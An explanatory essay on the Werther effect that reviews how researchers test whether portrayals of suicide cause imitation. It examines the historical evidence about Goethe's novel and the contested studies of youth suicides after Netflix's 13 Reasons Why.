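# Imitation of fictional conduct and the Werther effect

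## What is the Werther effect, and how can a story be shown to cause imitation?

Readers who are in distress or having thoughts of suicide should contact a local crisis line.

The Werther effect is a rise in suicides or suicide attempts caused by a portrayal or report of a suicide. It is named after the hero of a novel that Goethe published in 1774, which some contemporaries blamed for deaths among its readers. People also worry more broadly that audiences imitate what characters do, but suicide is one of the few acts for which countries keep good enough records to check. Most of the research has been on news, though. Mindframe's *Evidence and research*, an Australian summary of the field, counts 168 studies of news and information media and 54 of entertainment.

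The sociologist David Phillips coined the term "Werther effect" in work on newspaper reports of real suicides, not fictional ones. Phillips (1974), in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide*, took suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967 and counted American suicides in the month of each story, or in the following month if the story ran after the 23rd. He estimated how many deaths would have occurred without the story by averaging the same calendar month in the year before and the year after. Deaths were above this estimate 26 times and below it 7 times. If the stories made no difference, deaths would be equally likely to fall above or below the estimate, and 26 or more results out of 33 would be above it about 7 times in 10,000.

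"The story caused imitation" can mean several things, and people arguing about fiction tend to switch between them. It can mean that the story prompted one person's suicide. That may be true even if the total number of suicides stays the same, for instance because the story kept someone else from suicide. It can also mean that more people died by suicide than would have without the story.

The story may also have changed only the method or timing of suicides that would have happened anyway. Pirkis, Blood and colleagues (2018), in *Suicide and the news and information media*, reviewed five studies of a single how-to book and accepted that it had influenced some people's choice of method, but this doesn't show that more people died. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim had argued that suggestion at most hastens deaths that would have happened anyway. Phillips replied that if deaths had been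 brought forward by a month or two, a dip should follow, and he found none. He acknowledged that the extra deaths might still have been brought forward by years, been wholly additional, or included some of each, and that his figures could not distinguish these possibilities.

The most ambitious claim is that stories change people's dispositions, meaning their lasting tendencies to act, feel or judge in certain ways across different situations. Even a real spike in deaths is poor evidence for this if it fades within weeks, because a story can lead a person already in crisis to suicide without changing their character.

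### What each kind of study can establish

A case report describes someone who had read the book or seen the film before acting. It can establish that the story came first. Sometimes a note, or what a survivor tells a doctor, also shows that the story was on the person's mind. But a case report provides no comparison with what would have happened without the story. If a tenth of a country's teenagers watched a series, then about a tenth of the teenagers who died by suicide that month would have watched it even if it had no effect.

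Population studies compare total deaths or hospital visits after a story with totals from another time or place. They cover whole regions or countries because suicide is too rare for smaller populations to yield numbers worth analysing. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* that these studies cannot establish whether the people who died had seen the portrayal. The totals also show only the net effect, so they would not change if a programme harmed some viewers and helped as many others. Such help is possible because some stories may bring about the Papageno effect, a fall in suicidal thoughts or acts after a story in which someone gets through a suicidal crisis.

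Monthly totals also hide the order of events. A high count for April doesn't show whether the deaths came before or after a broadcast on the 20th. Phillips got round this by comparing stories published early in a month with those published late. If the stories were responsible, most of the excess deaths after early stories should fall in the same month, while more of those after late stories should fall in the next. In his data, 98% of the excess after early stories fell in the month of publication, against 47% after late ones.

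The interrupted time series is the most developed kind of population study. Analysts take a long run of regular counts, project the earlier trend past the event, and measure how far the real counts depart from the projection. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard equation:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 T X_t$$

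$Y_t$ is the outcome in month $t$, $T$ is the number of months since the records begin, and $X_t$ is 0 before the event and 1 after it. $\beta_0$ is the starting level, $\beta_1$ is the trend before the event, and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope after it. $\beta_2$ is the sudden jump at the event, but only if the last term counts time from the event. The first two terms alone, extended past the event, give the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the event if nothing else had changed.

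The inference depends heavily on that last condition. One partial remedy is a control outcome, a series that should not change if the story is responsible. For a teenage drama, this might be deaths among people over sixty.

Analysts also have to specify in advance the shape of the effect they expect, whether a brief jump, a lasting one or a slow climb after a delay. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against picking the shape after seeing the results, because with enough shapes to choose from, one will usually fit some chance fluctuation in the data. With fiction, even the start date is hard to set, because trailers run before a release and streaming audiences watch whenever they like. For two of the studies in their review, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reanalysed the original counts, modelling the month before release separately.

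Surveys reach individual viewers, at the cost of measuring thoughts and moods instead of deaths. A one-off survey can't separate what a film does to people from who chooses to watch it. Till, Tran and colleagues (2014), in *Associations between Film Preferences and Risk Factors for Suicide*, questioned 943 people online and found more suicidal thinking among those who preferred film noir and dramas about particular social milieus. Perhaps the films darkened their mood, but people in low spirits may equally well seek out sad films. (The number of films with a suicide that a person had seen bore no relation to suicidal thinking in the same data.)

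Following the same viewers over time is better, because researchers can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. But viewers still choose whether to watch and when to stop, and those whose state is already worsening may be the most likely to stop. Samples are also a problem in this research, much of which concerns *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix drama whose first season, in 2017, dealt with a schoolgirl's death by suicide. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a systematic review of research on the series, lists thirteen publications on suicide-related effects among its viewers. All of them relied on viewers' own reports, and only two drew on patients in clinical care.

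In principle, an experiment removes the selection problem because chance decides who watches. Uhls, Felt and colleagues (2021) tried this with American teenagers in *Investigating Viewership of Season 3 of "13 Reasons Why"*, telling some to watch the new season and others not to. Of the 157 who finished the study, 51 did the opposite of what they were told, and the team moved them into the group that matched their actual viewing. This is understandable with so few participants, but it reintroduces self-selection. For safety, the team also excluded anyone who had seriously considered suicide, the people the debate is about. They measured conversations and attitudes, and found that viewers talked about suicide more often than non-viewers. No ethical experiment could use deaths as its outcome, so even the strongest design cannot directly test whether a story causes imitative suicides.

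### Three signs of imitation

No single study design can establish imitation, so researchers look for a pattern that is hard to explain any other way. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, lists the usual three signs: suicides rise soon after the story, the rise occurs among people who resemble the character, and, where records allow a check, it involves the method shown.

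Timing alone is weak evidence, because other events in the same month could also explain a rise. The evidence is much stronger if the people affected resemble the character. A recession or a hard winter would not be expected to affect mainly teenage girls in the month after a drama about a teenage girl, but imitation would, if it works through identification (a viewer's sense of being like a character or sharing that character's point of view). A rise in the method shown, with other methods unchanged, strengthens the case further. But if a rise in one method is matched by a fall in the others, this suggests that people switched methods, and the total may not have changed. So the third sign, a rise in the method shown, is most persuasive when the total has also risen.

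The signs are most convincing when researchers specify the group and the time window before looking at the data. A team that searches every age band, both sexes and several months will find a rise somewhere and can usually think of a reason for it.

Phillips had only the first of the three, since his main figures did not break deaths down by age, sex or method. He made up for it with other checks. Suicides rose more after stories that got more publicity, though only a handful of stories were in the most publicized group, and the rise was mainly in the places where the story had run. He also considered whether grief explained the rise. If it did, the death of a president should have had a bigger effect than the death of someone few readers had heard of. Suicides rose after five of eight presidents' deaths and fell after the other three, about what chance would produce.

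*Imitation and Suicide* (1984) extended Phillips's data to 1977 and again found that suicides rose after stories about prominent people. It also raised a possibility Phillips had not excluded ten years earlier, that the business cycle caused part of the rise, since more prominent suicides may occur in years when the economy turns down. Phillips's method of averaging the year before and the year after corrects for a steady trend, but not for a bad year between two better ones.

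### A worked example

Suppose that a film about a suicide comes out in an invented country on the first of April. Going by an average month, researchers expect 150 suicides, and they count 177. The rate ratio is the observed rate divided by the expected rate, here 177/150 = 1.18, or 18% more than expected. (The figure is a realistic one: Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues got 1.18 when they pooled the two better studies of suicides after fictional portrayals.)

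Chance alone would rarely produce 27 extra deaths in a month. When events happen independently, the monthly count typically differs from its expected value by about the square root of that value. The square root of 150 is 12.2, so the excess is about 2.2 times the typical variation. A count that high would occur in roughly one month in sixty without any film. Most researchers would take that as evidence of a real increase.

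Now suppose suicides in this country always rise in spring, and a normal April has 165. The ratio falls to 177/165 = 1.07. The excess is 12 deaths, slightly less than the chance variation of 12.8, so chance alone could explain it. Only the expected number has changed, and most disputes over population studies are about that number.

A trend can distort the ratio in the same way. If the 150 was last April's count and suicides have been rising by 5% a year, the expected count for this April is 157.5 and the ratio is 1.12. If suicides have been falling, last year's count overstates the expected number and hides part of any real effect.

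Autocorrelation is the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. In the monthly suicide rates of American boys, Romer estimated that about 0.4 of one month's departure from trend carried over into the next. If March had already run 20 deaths above normal, before anyone could have seen the film, the same carry-over would give April 8 extra deaths unrelated to the film. The expected count becomes 158, and the ratio is again 1.12. Analysts who ignore autocorrelation also end up too confident, because they treat each month as independent evidence when it partly repeats the month before.

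The square root of the expected count tends to understate chance variation, because real counts tend to vary more than counts of independent events would. Statisticians call this over-dispersion. If the variance were twice the expected count, the chance variation around 150 would be 17.3 deaths instead of 12.2, and the original excess of 27 would be less than 1.6 times the chance variation instead of 2.2 times.

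Reviewers use such weaknesses to rate a study's risk of bias, meaning how far its design could have distorted its result. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues included twelve studies of fictional portrayals, rating four at moderate risk and eight at serious risk, after excluding two others at critical risk. Among the studies of deaths, the most common weakness was the one in the example, an expected number that did not account for the long-term trend.

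Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that do not. It distorts the literature as a whole, so care within a single study cannot remove it. Suppose that sixty teams each examine a different, harmless film. About one of them should, by chance, see a month as bad as 177 when 150 were expected. If only that team publishes, the literature will consist of one alarming paper, even though the film was harmless and the paper's arithmetic is correct.

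Reviewers look for signs of missing studies by plotting each result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly around the true value, so a gap on the side where null or reassuring results should fall suggests that some were never published. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues saw likely publication bias among the studies of deaths and possible bias among the studies of attempts, although six studies in each group are too few to show much of a pattern.

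## Did Goethe's novel set off a wave of suicides?

None of these methods works on the case that gave the Werther effect its name, because no reliable counts of suicides exist for the 1770s. The evidence consists of the book's great popularity, some official measures against it, a small number of deaths that people blamed on it, and many claims that there were more.

In *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel told mostly in letters, a young man named Werther falls in love with Lotte, who is engaged to Albert and marries him. Werther goes away but returns, unable to give her up, and dies by suicide. Goethe drew on the 1772 suicide of an acquaintance, Karl Wilhelm Jerusalem. According to Duncan (2013), in *Goethe, Werther, Reading, and Writing*, most readers considered Jerusalem and Werther interchangeable. This complicates the novel's standing as the founding case of imitation from fiction,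 because its first readers took it partly as a report of real events.

The book came out at the end of September 1774 and sold very fast. Sauerland (2010), in *Wertherfieber*, records about thirty editions of the first version by 1790, and translations into French in 1775, English in 1779 and Italian in 1781. A 46-year-old royal physician wrote that he had needed two weeks' rest before he dared start the second volume. Admirers wore Werther's blue tailcoat with brass buttons, yellow waistcoat, yellow leather breeches and boots, with a grey felt hat on unpowdered hair. Others made pilgrimages to Jerusalem's grave and sang around it. When the grave disappeared in 1779, a local innkeeper put up a mound with an urn on it in his garden and told visitors it was the grave.

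Readers did imitate Werther, and some clearly identified with him. But copying his coat was easy, and we can infer little from its popularity about how many readers would also imitate his suicide.

### Three bans that were mostly something else

Of the three cities where popular accounts often report bans, Leipzig, Copenhagen and Milan, only Leipzig banned the book itself. Listing them together wrongly suggests that three governments were reacting to a wave of deaths. Leipzig's theology faculty obtained the ban at the start of 1775, three or four months after publication. It may have formally lasted fifty years, as The New World reports, but Sauerland writes that officials enforced it loosely and that the novel's Leipzig publisher went on printing copies for some time. The theologian Johann August Ernesti called the novel "an apology and recommendation of suicide", as translated in Kaminski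 (2023), *Lives and Deaths of Werther*. His objection was to what the book taught and did not depend on any deaths having occurred.

In 1776 the Danish government stopped a planned translation into Danish after asking the Copenhagen theology faculty for its opinion. Kornerup, in *Om Oversættelsen af Goethes »Werther«*, traced the later history in the chancellery's files. In 1814 a student named Bernhoft asked to publish his own translation, and the chancellery replied that the old prohibition stood. He published it in Norway in 1820. A Danish edition finally appeared in 1832, and Kornerup found no sign that the translator had applied for permission or that anyone had tried to stop him.

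The Milan story comes from Goethe. According to Eckermann's *Conversations with Goethe in the Last Years of His Life*, Goethe said at dinner on 3 April 1829 that the bishop had quietly bought up the whole edition of an Italian translation soon after it appeared. Goethe said he had been pleased that the bishop had the good sense to see that *Werther* was a bad book for Catholics. Thorson (1998), in *Självmordsepidemi efter ”den unge Werther”?*, a short article by a Swedish physician, attributes the purchase to a parish priest instead.

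### The deaths people blamed on the book

Mestas (2023), *The 'Werther Effect' of Goethe's Werther*, is the most thorough search for suicides linked to the novel. It collected the cases that earlier scholars had noted, then searched digitised newspapers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland for reports since 1774 that connected a suicide with the novel. Of the 7,473 articles returned, only twelve described a particular death as an imitation of Werther. Those twelve contained eight cases that the earlier literature had missed.

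A wave is a cluster in time, and these cases don't cluster around the novel's publication. The eight new ones date from 1780, 1835, 1845, 1873 (two), 1876, 1880 and 1903. Three of the twelve articles come from the eighteenth century, and two of those concern the same death, in Kiel in 1777. The search therefore found press reports from the time of only two deaths in the novel's first sixty years, the first of them two and a half years after publication. The archives hold far more newspapers from the late nineteenth century than from the eighteenth, which must explain part of this. But the same archives also yielded warnings about the book from as early as November 1774, so they do include some of the press from those years.

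The list of previously known cases is longer. Pessimists Archive's *The 1774 Novel Blamed for Youth Suicide*, a newsletter article, counts nineteen in Mestas's table. It says that ten are linked to the book only because the person owned it, and that two have a direct tie to it. This tally needs some care, because its cases begin in 1755, nineteen years before the novel was published. At least one often-repeated case has been debunked, according to Mestas, by Bachleitner's history of Austrian censorship. It was one of five deaths that a Salzburg newspaper listed in a 1922 anniversary essay.

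Researchers cannot test these anecdotes against death totals. Churches treated suicide as a sin and the law treated it as a crime until the nineteenth century, so officials recorded fewer suicides than occurred. Death certificates also gave little detail about circumstances. Arendt's *Reporting on suicide between 1819 and 1944* compares Austrian suicide rates with press coverage over more than a century, but its data start 45 years after the novel was published, so they cannot show the trend before it.

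Even a perfect register might not have settled the question. Suppose the German-speaking lands had 1,000 suicides in a normal year (an invented figure). Chance alone would typically move the total by about 32 in either direction. Mestas's old and new cases total 27, spread over more than a century. Even if the novel had caused all of them in 1775, that year's total could still have been within the usual variation. Thorson mentions that Durkheim similarly accepted that suggestion could lead to suicide but doubted that the numbers would show in national statistics.

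### What a copy beside the body proves

Reporters usually blamed the novel because a copy lay near the person who had died, or because a note mentioned it. A copy shows that the person had the book and perhaps had been reading it recently. As with any case report, there is no comparison group. Nobody recorded how many people died by suicide without a copy nearby, or how many living readers kept one by the bed, and newspapers didn't treat a death near some other book as evidence of that book's influence.

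A person who really had been reading Werther on the day of their suicide may have got the idea from the novel. Or they may have already been in despair over a love affair and turned to the most famous book on the subject. They may also have already decided to die and used Werther to give the act a meaning that others would recognise, in which case the book influenced how the death looked but didn't cause it.

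Notes are better evidence. The one from Kiel referred to Werther, and a student's note of 1873 said that the novel had made dying easier. It is hard to read these and conclude that the story played no part. They can't show that the writer would otherwise have lived, but "a few people died partly under the influence of this book" is a reasonable thing to believe on the strength of them. (A Salzburg newspaper printed the 1873 note in full, which, going by modern research on news, may have done some harm of its own.)

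Resemblance to the character is important evidence of imitation in a modern population study, but it is much weaker evidence here. Most of the people in Mestas's new cases had used the method shown in the novel, and many had been unhappy in love. Those features led reporters to think of Werther, so a death without them was less likely to get onto the list. Some newspapers called a dead man "Werther" merely because he had been lovesick, with no sign that he had read the book.

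The novel may also have turned some readers away from suicide, and newspapers had no reason to report those cases. Thorson retells the case of a writer named Moritz, who had come close to suicide and thought of himself as a second Werther. He decided against it, sought out Goethe, and wrote a book about his own unhappy passion.

### Goethe as a witness

People who believe in the epidemic often quote Goethe's autobiography. In a volume published in 1814, he wrote that his friends had thought they must turn poetry into reality, act out the novel and, if need be, die as its hero did, and that what began among a few later happened among the public at large. But he was writing forty years afterwards and gave no names or numbers. He also didn't distinguish between acting out the novel and dying, so it's unclear how much of what "happened" was suicide.

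Goethe's actions at the time suggest that he took the worry seriously. The first edition opened with a motto that offered the book to sensitive souls in Werther's position, and Kaminski finds it reasonable to read this as an open invitation to identify with him. In 1775 Goethe kept that motto and added a second, in which the dead Werther tells the reader to be a man and not imitate him. He then revised the text for an edition of 1787, working the changes in so carefully that few readers paid them any attention. In one new passage, Werther looks through his diary and is amazed at how knowingly he has entangled himself. Kaminski cites the scholar Dieter Welz, who thinks Goethe rewrote the text to put more distance between reader and hero.

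Some accounts attribute the revision to the death of Christel von Lassberg, a young woman in Weimar, where Goethe lived. Mestas dates her death to 1788, but this must be a mistake. Mestas cites a volume of Goethe's letters and diaries that ends in 1786, and a death in 1788 could not have prompted a revision that appeared in 1787. Thorson gives the date as 16 January 1778. She reportedly had the novel with her, though accounts differ on where she was carrying it. The new edition appeared nine years after her death, which may have weighed on Goethe but can't have prompted him to revise the novel immediately.

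### Silence or exaggeration?

Mestas offers two possible explanations for why the newspapers contain so few cases but so much talk of an epidemic. Editors may have left many deaths unreported, perhaps to prevent imitation. Or moralists may have exaggerated a handful of deaths to strengthen the argument against suicide.

Only one article gives direct evidence that newspapers withheld reports of such deaths. In its report on the Kiel death, the *Reichspostreuter* said that it could describe more such events but would hold back, citing the grief of the bereaved family and adding that a single example was enough to prove the book dangerous. It then praised the cities that had banned the novel and called for a new one that would denounce suicide. Because the newspaper was campaigning against the book, its hint at further cases is weak evidence, though it may have been true. A lack of reports could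 mean either that editors suppressed stories or that they had none to print.

The case for exaggeration is stronger, mainly because the alarm came first. The dramatist Lessing recommended a different ending, out of concern about suicides, in a letter of 26 October 1774, within about a month of publication. In November the *Reichspostreuter* wrote of trembling at what might follow. In April 1775 the Hamburg pastor Johann Melchior Goeze warned of how many young men might find themselves in Werther's situation, and three days later he predicted Sodom and Gomorrah. These were all forecasts, and once people expect deaths from a book, any death with a copy nearby looks like confirmation.

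The novel's critics also had concerns besides suicide. History Today's *The Media's First Moral Panic* places the controversy among wider fears about young people reading too much, which contemporaries called "reading fever" or "reading lust". Steinberg (1999), in *The "Werther effect"*, argues that the quarrel over the novel hid a more awkward argument about people's right to self-determination.

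Describing Leipzig in 1783, Heidecke recalled that everyone had been certain young people in every city would die like Werther every year, but remarked that so far not one had done so for his Lotte. This was an exaggeration, since the papers had reported the Kiel death six years earlier, but it's hard to imagine anyone writing it in a city that had just lived through an epidemic of suicides.

Most later researchers have reached the same conclusion. Thorson searched the library collections in Stockholm and found a few cases but no convincing evidence of an epidemic, and a longer paper with Öberg in 2003 agreed. Phillips himself conceded in his 1974 article that widespread imitation of the hero "was never conclusively demonstrated". Thorson and Öberg add that the answer depends on how one defines an epidemic. Thorson's earlier article quotes a Stockholm medical officer who held that three cases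 are an epidemic, and by that standard *Werther* caused one.

### How the epidemic became a fact

Novelists and playwrights wrote about the epidemic early on. In the play *Das Werther-Fieber*, which existed by 1776, the father saves the hero by sending him to America, and Mestas mentions several novels from those years whose characters die by suicide after reading Goethe. The claimed numbers grew later. In 1898 a paper in Graz asked how many thousands of suicides the book had caused, and in 1915 the Vienna *Reichspost* repeated a saying that it had caused more suicides than it contained letters. Mestas and Arendt, in *Suicide of a Tenor Amidst the Stage Setting*, found a 1927 news report whose headline called a recent death a late arrival of the Werther epidemic.

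Some of the testimony changed as it was repeated. Pessimists Archive quotes an author who said in 1813 that the novel had caused more suicides than the most beautiful woman in the world. Thorson credits what appears to be the same witticism to Madame de Staël, but gives it as a claim that the book caused several suicides among the world's more beautiful women.

Scholars repeat the story too. *Anomie or Imitation?*, a statistical study of celebrity suicides in 34 countries, states in its opening lines that the novel increased suicides in Europe. Kornerup, though careful about the Danish files, assumes the epidemic happened and uses it to argue that the Copenhagen theologians' fears were perhaps not so unfounded. Other writers do the reverse and treat the bans as proof of the epidemic. The Public Domain Review's *The Joys of Young Werther (1775)* says that numerous suicides were recorded within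 weeks of publication, but Mestas searched and found none from that period.

### The Japanese plays

In 1723, half a century before Goethe's novel, the Japanese authorities acted on the same fear. They banned kabuki plays about thwarted lovers who die together, following reports that real couples were doing the same. *The Kabuki Effect*, by Krysinska and Lester, describes a suicide epidemic in the early 1700s that was associated with such plays. The evidence is again reports and a ban, with no counts of suicides. But the order of events is more persuasive than in Leipzig, because the reports of deaths came before the ban.

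*Romeo and Juliet* is the obvious comparison, since its young lovers also kill themselves. Andriessen, replying to a letter by Krysinska and Lester, discusses the absence of any Werther effect after the play's first performances. This would be a useful counterexample, but nobody was looking for such deaths in the 1590s. The lack of reports may mean that nobody imitated the lovers, or only that nobody thought to blame the play.

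## Did 13 Reasons Why raise suicides among young people?

Several research teams were ready to look for a rise in suicides after *13 Reasons Why*. Netflix released all thirteen episodes, each about an hour long, on 31 March 2017. Uhls and colleagues describe the first season as the most tweeted-about show in streaming history. American records list suicides by month, age and sex, so researchers can test for an effect much more closely than they can for Goethe's novel, but they still disagree about the result.

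The series adapts a 2007 novel by Jay Asher. Hannah Baker, a 17-year-old, has died by suicide and left recordings addressed to the people she holds responsible. Each recording frames an episode.

Suicide-prevention groups objected to the series almost immediately. They worried most about the graphic scene of Hannah's death and the implication that seeking help is futile, according to Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (2019). Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues add in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (2020) that critics thought the series explained suicide too simply, romanticised Hannah and presented her death as a means of revenge. The makers had deliberately filmed the death graphically because they believed that seeing it would deter viewers from suicide.

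Netflix put warnings on three episodes and set up a website with sources of help. It added stronger warnings in May 2017. It cut the scene of Hannah's death in July 2019, according to *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*. The first two American studies of deaths had appeared about two months earlier.

### Three counts of deaths

Bridge and colleagues studied monthly suicide rates in three age groups of Americans aged 10 to 64 from January 2013 to December 2017, covering 180,655 deaths. They used two models. The first was the type of interrupted time series described earlier, with added terms for season and an adjustment for over-dispersion. The second, Holt-Winters, forecasts each month from running estimates of the level, trend and season.

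In the first model, the suicide rate at ages 10 to 17 rose by 28.9% in April 2017, with a 95% interval from 9% to 53%. In the second, 195 more people of that age died by suicide between April and December than forecast. Suicide rates in the two adult groups did not change significantly, and neither did homicides, which the team had included as a control outcome. Homicides are only a partial check, because they would not reveal a problem specific to teenage suicide, such as a link with the school year.

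The April rate was 0.57 per 100,000, the highest of any month in the five years. The United States had about 33 million people aged 10 to 17, so this comes to about 190 deaths, the figure that Courthouse News reported. If that was 28.9% more than expected, the expected number was about 147 and the excess was about 43. The interval for the excess runs from about 16 to 66. The forecasting model gives an April excess of 58, because the nine-month excess fell from 195 to 137 when the team left April out.

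A team led by Niederkrotenthaler, who also led the review of fictional portrayals described earlier, used a longer run of American records, from 1999 to 2017, and a slightly older group, ages 10 to 19. Netflix doesn't publish viewing figures, so the team collected 1.4 million tweets to judge when people were watching. Of the Twitter users who posted about the show between April and June, 84% first did so in April, and by the end of June interest had almost gone. The team therefore looked for a rise in suicides over those three months and found 94 more than expected in this age group, an increase of 13.3% with an interval from 5.5% to 21.1%. Suicides at older ages did not rise significantly.

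The third count comes from Ontario, where Sinyor and colleagues (2019) examined coroners' records of suicides among people under 30. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* gives their result as 264 deaths in the nine months after the release, 40 more than expected, a rise of 18%. This count is useful because it covers different people. The two American teams worked separately but largely counted the same deaths, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. However, suicides in Ontario rose about as much among people in their twenties as among teenagers, while neither American team found a significant rise among young adults.

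The results by sex are the most puzzling. Brackets show 95% intervals, and the Ontario figures compare 2017 with the previous three years.

| Analysis | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge and colleagues, ages 10–17, April | +35% (+12 to +64) | +15% (−11 to +50) |
| Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, ages 10–19, April | +14% (+1 to +27) | +27% (+6 to +48) |
| Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, ages 10–19, April to June | +12% (+3 to +22) | +22% (+7 to +36) |
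| Sinyor and colleagues, Ontario, under 30, nine months | +24% | +23% |

Both American teams had predicted a larger effect in girls, since the story is about a girl. Bridge and colleagues found a significant rise only in boys, while Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found one in both sexes, with a larger percentage rise in girls (27%). These results conflict less than they seem to, because Bridge and colleagues' confidence interval for girls, from a fall of 11% to a rise of 50%, includes 27%. Before the release, about 36 American girls aged 10 to 17 died by suicide in an average month, so a small change in the number of deaths makes a large difference to the percentage.

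The April results by sex are also fragile. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues repeated their analysis on the square roots of the monthly counts to check whether the skewed distribution of the data had affected the results. The April rises for boys and girls separately were no longer significant, but the three-month rises were significant.

### Was the rise already under way?

Daniel Romer, research director of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, has been the main critic of these findings. His first objection is that youth suicide was already rising steeply. Among young men aged 15 to 19, the rate rose by 20% from 2016 to 2017, too much for one television series to explain. Romer argues that Bridge and colleagues' forecast missed this rise, so they mistook it for an effect of the show, one that seemed to last until December.

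A *Formal Comment* (2020) replied that both models in the original study had allowed for the trend. This is true, but a model can allow for a trend and still estimate it wrongly. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, answered that Holt-Winters projects the recent trend as a straight line, while suicides among boys were rising along a curve.

A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the estimate of excess deaths depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Before the release, about 116 people aged 10 to 17 died by suicide in an average month, and the rate was growing by about 0.5% a month. If that growth had continued, ignoring seasonal variation, there would have been about 135 deaths a month for the rest of 2017. The actual average was just under 150, so the excess over nine months would be about 130 deaths instead of 195. But Bridge and colleagues'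 interval for the growth rate runs from 0.3% to 0.8% a month, which puts the excess anywhere from about 200 deaths at the lowest rate to about 20 at the highest.

Romer's own model may err in the other direction. It fits a curve to all sixty months, including the nine after the release, so any lasting effect of the series would have bent the curve upwards and been partly hidden. This matters much less for a jump in a single month, which a smooth curve can't follow. Romer found a significant rise among boys in April, as Bridge and colleagues pointed out, but no significant rise over the three months from April to June.

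The timing of the rise is a bigger problem for the claim that the series caused it. Romer found that boys' suicides were about as far above trend in March as in April, although Netflix didn't release the series until 31 March. Bridge and colleagues had also noticed the high number in March and attributed it to promotion, since a trailer came out on 1 March and Netflix advertised the series to young people throughout the month. They had also repeated their main analysis twice, once counting March as part of the post-release period and once leaving it out, and the results were consistent. Those checks make it less likely that the April result depends on how one classifies March, but they don't explain why March was high.

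Romer doubted that advertising a series could do as much harm as the series itself. Google searches about suicide had not noticeably increased before 6 April, and use of a crisis text line had not changed in March. The trailer therefore looks like a weak explanation for the rise in boys' suicides in March, because a trailer disturbing enough to cause deaths would probably also have led to more searches that month. More likely, the rise had another cause, which could well have lasted into April.

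Bridge and colleagues offered several possible reasons why a story about a girl would mainly affect boys. More boys than girls die by suicide, boys can identify with Hannah's distress, and a male character attempts suicide late in the season. Girls may also have been less affected because many had already read the novel. Any of these could be right, but they are less convincing because the team proposed them after its prediction about girls had failed.

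Romer overstated the case on one point, writing that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found no association for girls in their model for April. They reported 16 extra deaths among girls that month, with an interval from 3.5 to 28.4.

### Spring

In 2022 Romer published an analysis of weekly American suicide counts from 2013 to 2018, which could show whether boys' suicides had peaked in early March and fallen before the release, or kept rising through it. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summary, *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings*, adolescent suicides rise in spring and fall in the summer holidays. The apparent effect of the series disappeared after Romer removed this pattern, the longer trend and the autocorrelation.

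Hospital records show a similar seasonal pattern. *Trends and Seasonality of Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Suicidality*, which covers American children and adolescents from 2016 to 2021, reports rates 15% higher in April than in January and 37% lower in July. Because the series was aimed at teenagers and came out in spring, its effect is hard to separate from the seasonal rise.

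However, both earlier teams had built season into their models. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had eighteen earlier Aprils from which to estimate it, while Bridge and colleagues had only four. So the dispute is about how large a rise to expect in a normal April, and neither side's method settles that. An eighteen-year average may be too low if the school-year pattern has grown stronger. Romer's data contained only six Aprils, including April 2017 itself. If that month is used to define a normal April, the average includes part of whatever was unusual about it.

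Romer's position has also shifted. The 2020 reply to Bridge and colleagues stated that the monthly data showed no seasonal cycles after trend and autocorrelation were removed, and that ignoring season would if anything make a spring effect easier to find. Two years later, Romer gave season as the main explanation. The weekly analysis could still be right, since weekly data may show patterns that monthly data don't, but the shift is a reason to treat the question as open.

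The two sides disagreed again in letters to the journal. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to the Editor Re*, argued that the weekly analysis gave no valid reason to doubt the earlier findings, and pointed to several other studies that had reported harm. Romer (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, argued that several findings of harm did not settle the question, and again cited the rise in March.

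### The method shown

No study found a rise in suicides by the method shown, which one would expect if viewers were imitating Hannah. In Ontario, deaths by that method did not increase. Bridge and colleagues thought the American numbers were too small to analyse, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that the method typically accounted for no more than two deaths a month at ages 10 to 19. About 80 of the 94 excess deaths they measured involved a different and much more common method.

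They argue that most people who imitated the scene would survive, so imitation would show up mainly in hospital records rather than death records. They also suggest that the series may have prompted some people to act without determining the method they used. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that the deaths can't provide the third of the usual signs of imitation. Most of the extra deaths involved a common method, which is also what we would expect if the spring rise had nothing to do with Netflix.

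Hospital records offer some support for an effect. *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm* (Felton, 2023) estimated how many girls aged 10 to 19 visited American emergency departments each month after harming themselves. The patient survives in more than 99% of such visits. In April 2017 there were 10,460 visits, 1,297 (14%) more than forecast, with an interval from 6.5% to 23%. The effect lasted two months. Visits involving the method shown in the series were unusually high after its release, and boys showed no comparable spike.

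Felton's figures also seem to avoid the problem of the high March. In March 2017 there were 9,450 visits, or about 305 a day. The forecast for April was the same daily rate, but the actual rate was about 349, so among girls the jump came after the release. The result still depends on the forecast accounting correctly for seasonal changes, particularly as girls' hospital visits normally peak in April. Felton claims that further checks make a large bias unlikely, but not that such an estimate is free of bias.

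If Felton is right, this mostly resolves the puzzle about boys and girls. Girls attempt suicide more often than boys but die less often, so a series that affected girls could raise hospital visits without a visible rise in deaths. The boys' deaths would then need some other cause.

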